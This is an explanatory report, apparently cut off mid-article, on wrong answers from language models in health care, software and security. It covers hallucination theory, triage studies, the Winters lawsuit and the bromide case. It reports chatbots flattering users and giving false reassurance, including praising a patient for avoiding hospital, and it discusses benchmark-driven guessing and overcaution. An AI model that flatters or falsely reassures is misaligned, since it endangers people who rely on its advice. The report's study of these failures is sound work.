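# Wrong answers from language models in health care, software development and cyber security

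## How a wrong answer turns into harm

A large language model ("model" for short) is a program that learns from a very large amount of text and answers by predicting what comes next. Most people use one through a chatbot, a product such as ChatGPT that they can converse with. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can run commands or change systems as well as reply. Patients ask chatbots what might be causing a pain, and doctors ask them for a second opinion. Software developers use models to write code, and security staff use them to sort the alerts that monitoring software constantly raises.

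Many of the answers are good, but some are wrong. A wrong answer does harm only when a person or a program acts on it, so the amount of harm depends on how many people ask and what they do next, as well as on how often the model is wrong.

### Who is asking

At the start of 2026, more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, by OpenAI's count, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). By July the figure was more than 300 million, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, reports that 34% use chatbots for health at least sometimes, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The health research group KFF (2026) found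 that 29% of US adults use AI for health information monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Only 5% of the health users in Pew's survey called the information unhelpful, but this is weak evidence that it was right, because people who cannot judge an answer will often be pleased with a bad one.

According to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US doctors use at least one AI application in their practice. The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts doctors who are unsure which tools their practice offers. The most common use is summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, compared with 17% for help with diagnosis.

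Developers have gone furthest in adopting agents. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professionals for *AI Coding Agents* (2026) and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports lower daily use. In April 2026, 37% of its respondents used agents at work every day, up from 14% in 2025, and the share among developers alone was 40%. The surveys differ in date, sample and wording, so the true level is uncertain, but use is high and growing.

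Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports a survey of 536 people in which active use of AI among cyber security practitioners rose from 50% to 78% in a year. Only 27% of them called their deployment mature, according to SANS Institute (2026), the training company behind the survey. A related survey covered security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for intruders. Elastic, which sells security software, reports on its *2026 SANS SOC Survey* page that 79% of these centres use AI tools and 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

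### Where the answer comes from

Language models learn medicine and programming from examples rather than from rules that people write into them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes this process. A model consists of layers of simple connected units. When it makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections so that later attempts are better. A language model's examples are stretches of text, and its task is to predict how they continue. Developers call this stage pretraining. In a later stage, post-training, they train the model to answer questions helpfully.

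A language model answers a question by calculating which words, or fragments of words, would probably come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It doesn't look anything up unless the developers have added a search step, as in retrieval-augmented generation, where the model fetches documents and then bases its answer on them.

This works well for anything with a pattern, such as spelling, which models rarely get wrong, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Confident statements with no basis, like these, are called fabrications or, more commonly, hallucinations. In software, a typical fabrication is an instruction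 to install a package that does not exist.

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proved that pretraining leads to such errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. They compared two jobs: writing a valid statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. For a model fresh from pretraining,

err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_judge is how often the same model would misjudge statements in a test where half are valid and half are random errors. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, which is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the text it learned from, and is usually small after pretraining. So where a model cannot tell true statements from false ones,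 it will write false ones at a high rate. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The proof does not make fabrication inevitable in a finished product. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never fabricate, and post-training could make a model more likely to give that reply when it has no basis for an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this has not happened enough because of how models are scored. Most benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, more than "I don't know" earns, so developers who tune a model for the score end up with one that guesses. If benchmarks deducted a point for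 a wrong answer, the same guess would lose nearly a point on average.

### Why a wrong answer reads like a right one

A language model writes true and false sentences by the same process, so their grammar and assured tone are alike. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) studied 3,019 short answers from a small Apple model that runs on the user's device, all with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. Of these, 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. They trained a classifier to separate the right answers from the wrong ones using 15 features that a user can see, including length, readability, hedging words and the stated confidence. It scored 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

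A model of that size makes far more mistakes than the large models behind the main chatbots, so the counts do not apply to them. But misplaced confidence has been found elsewhere too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares models' confidence in their own answers with their confidence in answers from a user. The models assigned similar confidence to their own right and wrong answers. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user had supplied the answer and as high as 60% when the model had.

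Pandey and colleagues cut the rate of confident fabrication from 75% to 3% by asking the model the same question several times and withholding the answer when the replies disagreed. This method takes more computing and leaves more questions unanswered. Ordinary users see only one reply and have to judge it by reading it.

People without medical training do not judge a model's medical answers well. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) found that lay people rated an older model's answers about as highly as answers from real doctors, even when physicians had marked the model's answers as inaccurate. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) reported a less worrying result. Between 11% and 36% of its 115 participants accepted each piece of wrong advice as accurate, with the highest share for a headache with disturbed vision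 and the lowest for heartburn. However, the researchers labelled the advice themselves, without a clinician.

### Kinds of error

A wrong answer can recommend something harmful, such as an antibiotic for a patient who is allergic to it (an error of commission), or leave out something the patient needed, such as a urine test before the antibiotic (an error of omission). In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists rate thousands of possible actions in response to real requests for medical advice, and scored models for both kinds of error, giving more weight to severe ones. Omissions made up most of the severe errors. They are also harder to notice, because there is no wrong statement to spot.

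A tool that sorts things into harmful and harmless produces a false positive when it flags something harmless, such as an employee's ordinary login, and a false negative when it misses something harmful, such as an intruder's login. According to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), practitioners in the SANS survey complained of false positives and of trouble spotting new threats, which leads to false negatives.

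How much to trust an alarm depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that have the problem being looked for. Suppose 10 of 10,000 alerts are real attacks, a base rate of 0.1%. A tool that flags 90% of real attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless events will raise 9 true alarms and about 200 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 23 is real. If 1,000 of the 10,000 alerts are real attacks, the same tool will raise 900 true alarms and 180 false ones, so five alarms in six are real.

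### From the answer to the act

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his chest feels tight after lunch but does not mention that his arm aches too. The model returns advice on heartburn, which is reasonable for what he typed. Nobody else reads the advice before he takes an antacid and goes to bed. If he is having a heart attack, this delays his treatment by hours.

That error began with a question that left out facts. Connecting a chatbot to medical records supplies some of them, but the records can be out of date. OpenAI warns that a connected record may still list a medicine the patient has stopped taking. The company also tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should verify important information, which leaves the checking to patients, who may lack the medical knowledge to do it.

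A doctor who asks the same question can check the answer, and Wu and colleagues note that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, can weaken this review. For example, a security analyst might close an alert because the assistant labelled it harmless, without opening the log. Pressure from employers can have the same effect. In ISC2's *Rethinking AI Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), a survey of 856 security professionals who use AI, 24% said their employers often or very often expect them to act on AI output without fully understanding how it was produced. But 63% also said they now spend more time reviewing such output than a year before.

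An agent may act on a wrong answer immediately. If a chatbot wrongly suggests deleting a database, somebody still has to type the command, but an agent with the right permissions can run it itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates agents as a heightened risk because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

| Use | Who relies on the answer | How fast a mistake shows | Can anyone undo it? | Is there a cheap independent check? |
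|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to patients | The patient, often alone | Hours to years | Often not: lost time and injury remain | Limited: a call to a pharmacist or nurse line |
| Advice to doctors | The doctor, and a patient who may never see the answer | Hours to months | Partly: a doctor can stop a drug, but not always reverse its effects | Some: guidelines, tests, a colleague, all of which take time |
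| Software | The developer, then everyone who uses the program | Minutes for a crash, perhaps years for a security flaw | Usually, from a saved copy; not if data has leaked | Yes for whether it works; weaker for whether it is secure |
| Cyber security | The analyst and the whole organisation | Soon for a false alarm, perhaps months for a missed attack | An analyst can reopen an alert; nobody can recall stolen data | Partial: raw logs or a second tool |

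Answers are easiest to check in software development, because a developer can run the program and watch what it does. But a login page that accepts the right password can still let an attacker in by another route.

### Counting the harm

A simple formula puts these pieces together:

expected harm = number of answers × share seriously wrong × share not caught × severity

If 1% of a million answers are seriously wrong, that makes 10,000 errors, and if people catch half of those in time, 5,000 get through. The total harm also depends on how severe the errors are. If each uncaught error takes an hour to repair, the total is 5,000 hours of work. If one in a hundred puts somebody in hospital, the total is 50 people.

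The formula is crude. It treats the share of errors caught as fixed, but in practice people catch the obvious errors and miss the plausible ones. It also leaves out what would have happened without the model. Wu and colleagues worked out that giving no recommendation could have led to severe harm in 37% of their cases, so a tool that is sometimes wrong may still be better than no help. Finally, the formula doesn't account for whether errors happen one at a time or all together. If thousands of organisations use the same model, one mistake can repeat in all of them, and 61% of ISC2's respondents were very concerned about undetected errors spreading in this way.

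Still, harm can grow while models improve if use rises faster than the error rate falls. Fabrications have become less common, according to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. But in Stack Overflow's surveys, daily use of agents grew by a factor of 2.6 in about a year. Suppose the share of seriously wrong answers fell by half, from 1% to 0.5%, while the number of answers grew as much as agent use did. If people still caught half of the errors, about 6,600 would get through instead of 5,000.

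Weaker checking can have the same effect even if use doesn't grow. If the share of wrong answers falls from 1% to 0.6% but people now catch only a tenth of them, 5,400 wrong answers in the million get through. Wu and colleagues point out that the more accurate a model is, the more readily people accept its answers unchecked, including the wrong ones, which is a reason to expect checking to weaken as models improve. A security team that measures only the time saved may not notice the change, because a missed attack adds no work until the damage is discovered.

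In the SANS survey, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. Far more practitioners were using AI by then, and the survey counts those who noticed a problem, so the percentage could have risen even if the tools' error rate fell.

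## Advice to patients on how urgent a symptom is

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. He alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from getting treatment for the early symptoms of a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs that nearly killed him, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

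Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency. A chatbot does a form of triage when someone asks it whether a symptom can wait. It under-triages if it rates the case as less urgent than it is, and over-triages if it rates the case as more urgent. Winters alleges weeks of under-triage.

### The Winters lawsuit

The details come from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), in which his lawyers set out his side of the case. Its claims are allegations, and the lawyers selected the messages it includes from 13 months of chats.

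Winters started using GPT-4o in ChatGPT in June 2024 to ask about geography, politics and the Bible. He had long-standing gut and prostate problems and felt that doctors had dismissed them, so he began to ask about his health too. In October 2024 he asked why his thigh went numb. The chatbot listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers say that it gave such advice less often as the chats went on, and that by March 2025 it was giving him a daily schedule of supplement doses.

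On 4 June 2025 he had a sudden dizzy spell at home. Four days later another one forced him to stop mid-sermon. An emergency crew examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. It said he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". On 10 June he was too dizzy to walk back from the bathroom. He sent a photograph of the floor between himself and the chair, and the chatbot explained how to scoot across it.

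About two weeks before the embolism, the model told him he would need at least eight to ten more episodes before his condition counted as serious. When he mentioned people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it praised him for being brave. On 13 July, hours before he collapsed, he asked about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was "not something dangerous". Doctors then found large clots in both lungs.

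According to Tech Justice Law, the doctors concluded that lack of movement had led to the embolism, and thought that a series of smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. ChatGPT's advice to rest was an error of commission if weeks in the recliner caused the clots, but if he already had clots in early June, its failure to send him for tests, an error of omission, was the more important mistake. Both explanations could be true. Winters himself stresses the missed diagnosis, saying in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that ChatGPT wrongly attributed six weeks of serious symptoms to something else. A professional on the emergency crew had also told him that he seemed stable, which makes it harder to say how much of the delay was due to the chatbot.

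Winters argues that GPT-4o was a defective product with inadequate warnings, that OpenAI was negligent, and that the chatbot in effect practised medicine without a licence. He also makes claims about privacy and unfair business practices, and one against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly rushing the safety testing. He is seeking damages and a court order that would make ChatGPT end a conversation when the user needs immediate medical help and refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment. The court has grouped the case with other suits over ChatGPT, according to *AI in Health Care* (2026), a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. More suits have followed, including one described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

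OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical care, diagnosis or treatment, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026). His reply describes what the product is for, but doesn't address whether the messages to Winters were wrong or whether OpenAI should have expected people to rely on them.

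Even if every allegation is true, a single case cannot show how often such advice is wrong, or whether people would choose better without a chatbot. Answering those questions requires an experiment with a comparison group.

### A trial with and without chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten short patient cases, such as a student who gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each case, on a five-point scale from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

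The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Everyone imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Each participant did at most two cases, and each group produced 600 responses.

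The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they were given the full text of a case with no person involved. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

The course of action matters more than the diagnosis when somebody is deciding whether to go to hospital. The models alone chose it correctly 56.3% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o did best, at 64.7%, and Llama 3 worst, at 48.8%. The models were much better at naming possible illnesses than at judging urgency, so even a participant who passed on every symptom and followed the advice exactly would often have made the wrong choice. People using the models chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. In all four groups, people tended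 to underestimate how urgent the case was.

### Where the right answer got lost

The chats help explain the gap between 94.9% and 34.5%. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. So roughly 26 percentage points were lost because the chatbot didn't mention a relevant condition, and at least another 34 were lost between the chat and the participant's final answer.

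Part of the first loss came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the opening message contained only some of the information needed, even though the participants had the whole case in writing. Participants added symptoms later in seven of those 16, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Doctors ask questions because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which left the chatbot less room to suggest something else.

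The chatbots also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, they started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. In two others, they focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot gave a British user part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The most worrying example involved a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. Two participants described the symptoms in very similar words. One chatbot reply correctly recommended emergency care, and the other recommended lying down in a dark room. Someone who got the second reply could not have known that a slightly different message might have produced the correct one.

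Accuracy fell more when people had to use the replies. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions in a conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, barely better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers, mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions. One participant justified a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident", although a model's tone is a poor guide to whether it is right. Other participants noticed mistakes and steered the conversation away from them.

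The trial is limited by its participants, who were not ill and earned £2.25 each for taking part. A person with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or might be too frightened to. People can also do the right thing without naming the illness, so the low score for identifying conditions makes the chatbots look less useful than the score for choosing actions does.

The other limit is the age of the data, which the researchers collected between August and October 2024. The models of late 2026 are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether their users would do better too. Their caution was reasonable, because the 2024 models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which the people using them scored below 20% in the study. The researchers also replaced the participants with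 language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did, and did poorly on different cases.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, had cut factual problems in health answers by 71%, according to ArentFox Schiff. That should help with the chatbots' own mistakes, but people in the 2024 trial often failed to act on a correct suggestion from the chatbot. To fix that, a chatbot has to ask about symptoms the user has left out and then give one clear instruction. A count of factual errors does not measure whether it does either.

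### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested its triage and reported in *Nature Medicine* the same year that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than they required. The figure received a lot of press coverage.

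The test had no human participants. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, describe how it worked. Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes in 30 pairs. One vignette in each pair included measurements, such as blood test results, and the other gave only the symptoms and history. Each vignette came in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and gender, for a total of 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters:

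- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

It also had to state how confident it was and rely only on the information in the message, without asking questions.

Some versions contained false reassurance. According to ArentFox Schiff, the odds of a shift in the triage answer were 11.7 times as high when the reassurance was present. This matters because real people often repeat reassurance they have heard from others, or play down a symptom themselves.

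The researchers also checked whether ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis message, which directs people to help, when a user described suicidal thoughts. The message failed to appear in 10 of 14 scenarios, according to ArentFox Schiff. With only 14 scenarios, the true failure rate could be well above or below 71%. But the result is easier to interpret than the triage scores, because checking whether a message appeared doesn't require judging how soon a patient should be seen.

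### What the 52% is made of

Fraile Navarro and colleagues, most of them at Macquarie University in Sydney, checked the released data and found that the headline figure covers only 64 responses, 33 of which rated the urgency too low. For many of the 60 vignettes, the original researchers accepted two neighbouring answers, such as C or D. The figure covers only the four vignettes with D as the single right answer, each of which had 16 responses.

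Two of those four vignettes describe an asthma attack, and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 28 of 32 responses about asthma but only 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis. The combined rate, 33 of 64, is a poor estimate of how it would handle a stroke or a heart attack.

The right answer for the asthma cases is also open to dispute. In the version without measurements, the patient can still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. A doctor on the Macquarie team, who has worked in emergency departments, did not agree that D was the only defensible answer.

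The Macquarie researchers then tested whether the format of the question affected the results. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, so they used other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For their first study, language models wrote 17 new cases under a doctor's direction. Five models gave the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time under exam rules like Mount Sinai's, and 70.1% of the time when they got a message written like a patient's and could answer freely.

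The difference was much bigger in one asthma case. Each model answered it 25 times by choosing a letter and 25 times in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care, GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times and Gemini 3 Flash 6 times, but all three recommended emergency care every time in their own words. Two Claude models got the case right every time in both formats. Related work by some of the same researchers offers a partial explanation for the difference. In smaller open models, the internal signals linked to medical content were active while the model read the case, but inactive when it picked a letter.

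An early version of the paper concluded from this that natural conversation fixes the problem, but the second study contradicted that. This time the researchers gave six models the standard version of each of the 60 original vignettes, in four formats. A doctor checked that the rewrites in a patient's style kept all the facts.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Within the accepted range | Under-triage in the four emergency vignettes |
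|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with exam rules | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, without exam rules | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text did slightly worse than the exam format overall, and much worse on the emergencies. The earlier general claim was therefore withdrawn, but the answer format can still raise or lower the score considerably. In the last two rows of the table, the models received the same patient's message, yet the under-triage rate was 50.0% when they wrote freely and 20.8% when they had to pick a letter.

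The free-text answers were less alarming than a rate of 50% suggests. All the answers to emergencies that were rated too low were at level C, one step below the right level. For ketoacidosis without measurements, a typical reply was that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they had no way to check. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged the replies. They had to reduce each reply to its main recommendation, so "be seen today" became a C. The Macquarie doctor reviewed 23 replies from across the study, and 20 seemed clinically safe.

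That is a fair defence of the models, but it assumes that the patient carries out the plan. A sick person may follow only part of a reply with two tests, a threshold and an exception. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people failed to take up much simpler information. The short answer "emergency department now" may therefore protect a patient with ketoacidosis better than a fuller one, even if a doctor would call both correct.

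The replication does not clear ChatGPT Health either, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the product, and their second study left out the versions with false reassurance and other changes. On the standard versions alone in the Mount Sinai data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies and gave an acceptable answer to 80.0% of all 60 vignettes, close to the 81.8% for the six other models. Much of its trouble therefore appeared when the details varied. The Macquarie team also ran all 16 versions of two of the emergency vignettes on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus did so in only 7 of 16 versions for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis, and its answers varied most when the message contained a misleading cue. This supports Mount Sinai's concern about reassurance, at least for some models.

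Together, the two papers give good reason to think that chatbots sometimes rate emergencies as less urgent than they are, especially when the message plays down the symptoms. They do not support the claim that a chatbot will miss half of the emergencies people bring to it.

### Missed emergencies and needless visits

A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency, but it would be useless and harmful. People would lose time and money, some would have tests they didn't need, and patients who could have stayed at home would fill emergency departments and make people who needed emergency care wait longer.

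Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about a symptom and 1% of them, 10,000 people, have an emergency. The chatbot misses 20% of the emergencies and wrongly sends 5% of everyone else to hospital. As a result, 2,000 people with an emergency stay at home, and 49,500 people make needless visits. The developers then make the chatbot more cautious, so that it misses only 10% of emergencies but wrongly sends 15% of the others. Now 1,000 people with an emergency stay at home, and 148,500 people make needless visits. The change leads to 99 more needless visits for each additional emergency caught.

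Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on what would happen to the people a less cautious chatbot misses. If one in ten of them would have died, the more cautious chatbot saves 100 lives, with 990 extra visits for each life saved, and many people would accept that. If nearly all of them would have got worse within an hour or two and gone to hospital anyway, with no lasting damage, the case for the extra caution is much weaker. The number of extra visits is so high because 99% of those asking have no emergency, so even a small increase in caution affects a great many of them.

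In practice, models both underestimate and overestimate urgency. In the second Macquarie study, judges marked the urgency in free-text answers to patient-style messages as too low 137 times and too high 170 times. When the messages included measurements, they marked it too low 34 times and too high 76 times. When the messages gave only symptoms and history, the counts were 103 too low and 94 too high, and the share of acceptable answers fell from 84.7% to 72.6%. Messages without measurements are the more realistic test, because someone at home with a new symptom usually has no test results.

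Bean and colleagues point out that companies may have an incentive to make chatbots overcautious, because a missed emergency is worse for them than an unnecessary trip to the doctor. In their trial, they found no significant sign that chatbots made people rate the cases as more urgent. They still recommend watching for this effect, so that health services are not overwhelmed as more people use these tools.

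Besides adjusting how cautious a model is, developers can give it better information or help it use information better, which can reduce both kinds of error at once. Fraile Navarro and colleagues instructed models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon somebody must see the patient. For example, a slipped disc may be serious and still wait a week. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant gave an acceptable answer in 90.0% of cases, up from 74.2% for the same messages without it, though the exact gain is uncertain because this was a single run. In the same run, the two Claude models did slightly worse when they reasoned at length before answering, mainly because they over-triaged cases with no measurements.

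### Longer conversations

The Mount Sinai and Macquarie studies both scored a single reply. In practice, a chatbot can ask a question and change its advice based on the answer, as a triage nurse would. In the Macquarie study, 60% of the free-text replies made the advice depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. The conversations stopped there, so the study didn't test whether the next reply would have been right. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider this the most important missing experiment, and suggest writing the patient's answers in advance so that every model that asks gets the same facts.

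Longer conversations can also make a chatbot's advice worse. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, according to ArentFox Schiff. In April 2025, the company also withdrew an update to its model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A chatbot with this tendency gives unreliable advice on urgency to patients who would rather not go to hospital.

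This is closer to what Winters describes. His lawyers count several hundred messages of inaccurate medical advice, many of which built on a diagnosis the chatbot had already made. After ChatGPT had diagnosed dysautonomia, each new dizzy spell looked like an expected part of his recovery. Someone reading the same facts for the first time (a man of 55, weeks in a chair, repeated dizziness and now a tender groin) might well have thought of a clot. ChatGPT had more information about Winters on 13 July than ever before, but according to the complaint it still told him the tenderness was harmless.

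The remedy he asks for, a chatbot that refuses to diagnose anything, would prevent this. The 2024 evidence suggests it would also have done the average user little harm, because people without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as people with one. That may be different with 2026 models. If they now help people choose better than a search engine does, refusing to diagnose would mean that some people with emergencies stay at home when a chatbot's advice would have led them to go to hospital.

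## Advice to patients on medicines and self-treatment

Many people who ask a chatbot about their health have already decided to treat themselves and want to know what to take. A pharmacist can ask what the product is for and what else the customer is taking. A chatbot usually answers straight away, and the person can then order the product online without speaking to anyone.

### The bromide case

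A 60-year-old man with no history of mental illness went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day of his admission he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors detained him for psychiatric treatment. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that he had bromism, or bromide poisoning. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range.

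Bromide was once an ingredient of many over-the-counter medicines for insomnia and anxiety, but the US regulator ended this use between 1975 and 1989, and bromism is now rare. The man had told staff that he took no medicines or supplements. The doctors worked out the cause partly from a routine blood test, which measured the bromide as chloride and so gave inconsistent results.

He spent three weeks in hospital, where he received fluids and an antipsychotic drug. As he improved, he explained what he had done. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him, and noticed that all the advice was about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out the chloride instead. He read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, then bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

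The poisoning is well documented, but ChatGPT's part in it rests on the patient's account, because the doctors never saw the chat. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and thought the reply was probably about some other use of bromide, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. So the model could produce an answer like the one he described, but the one he received may have been better or worse. The plan to give up chloride was his own, and if his account is right, the chatbot supplied the name of the substitute.

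If he asked only what can replace chloride, nothing in the question showed that he meant to eat the replacement. Bromide is a reasonable answer to a chemistry question but is dangerous in food, and the chatbot could have asked how he planned to use it.

OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, which say that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition (Live Science, *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*). The company also said it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice (Live Science, *Diagnostic dilemma*). Such a prompt helps only if the model detects that the question is about health.

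### Answers given without asking anything

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots give bad answers to ordinary health questions. Between September and December 2024, they put 222 questions based on common internet searches, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", to four chatbots. Doctors marked each answer as acceptable or problematic without knowing which chatbot had written it. They rated 21.6% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as problematic, 27.5% from Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% from GPT-4o and 43.2% from Llama. The share they considered unsafe, meaning that acting on the answer could harm the patient, ranged from 5% for Claude to about 13% for GPT-4o and Llama.

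The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient. The chatbots almost never asked such questions, but the doctors counted this as a fault only when it made the answer worse. For example, several chatbots recommended giving water to a sick or constipated child without asking the child's age, and water can kill a young baby. Gemini recommended potassium-rich foods to someone who wanted to lower their blood pressure quickly. This advice is risky for people who have chronic kidney disease or take certain medicines, because their bodies are less able to get rid of potassium.

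Draelos and colleagues estimate that even a 5% rate of unsafe answers would mean more than 2 million a month in the United States. The estimate is rough because only one doctor judged each answer, and the sample left out requests for general information, which the researchers considered less risky. They also had no figure for how often doctors give unsafe answers to the same questions.

A competition at Penn State produced similar results with questions that people wrote themselves. According to *Calling Doctor GPT*, 34 staff and students submitted 212 prompts with the chatbots' answers, and nine doctors judged 76.2% of the answers accurate. The organisers gave prizes for the most accurate answers and one for the most harmful, so the entries were not typical chats. The researchers then trained the models further on medical textbooks and guidelines. A panel of doctors and medical students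 preferred the original versions of Gemini and Llama, and had no clear preference between the two versions of ChatGPT. This is some evidence that the wrong answers were not mainly due to a lack of textbook knowledge.

Access to medical records should help more. Barnhart's *Solidarity or Segregation?* describes ChatGPT Health as combining a chatbot with a user's records and consumer health data. It could in principle check whether a user has kidney disease before recommending potassium. That data would probably not have included the bromide, which the man bought online and at first did not mention even to hospital staff.

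### Questions built on a mistake

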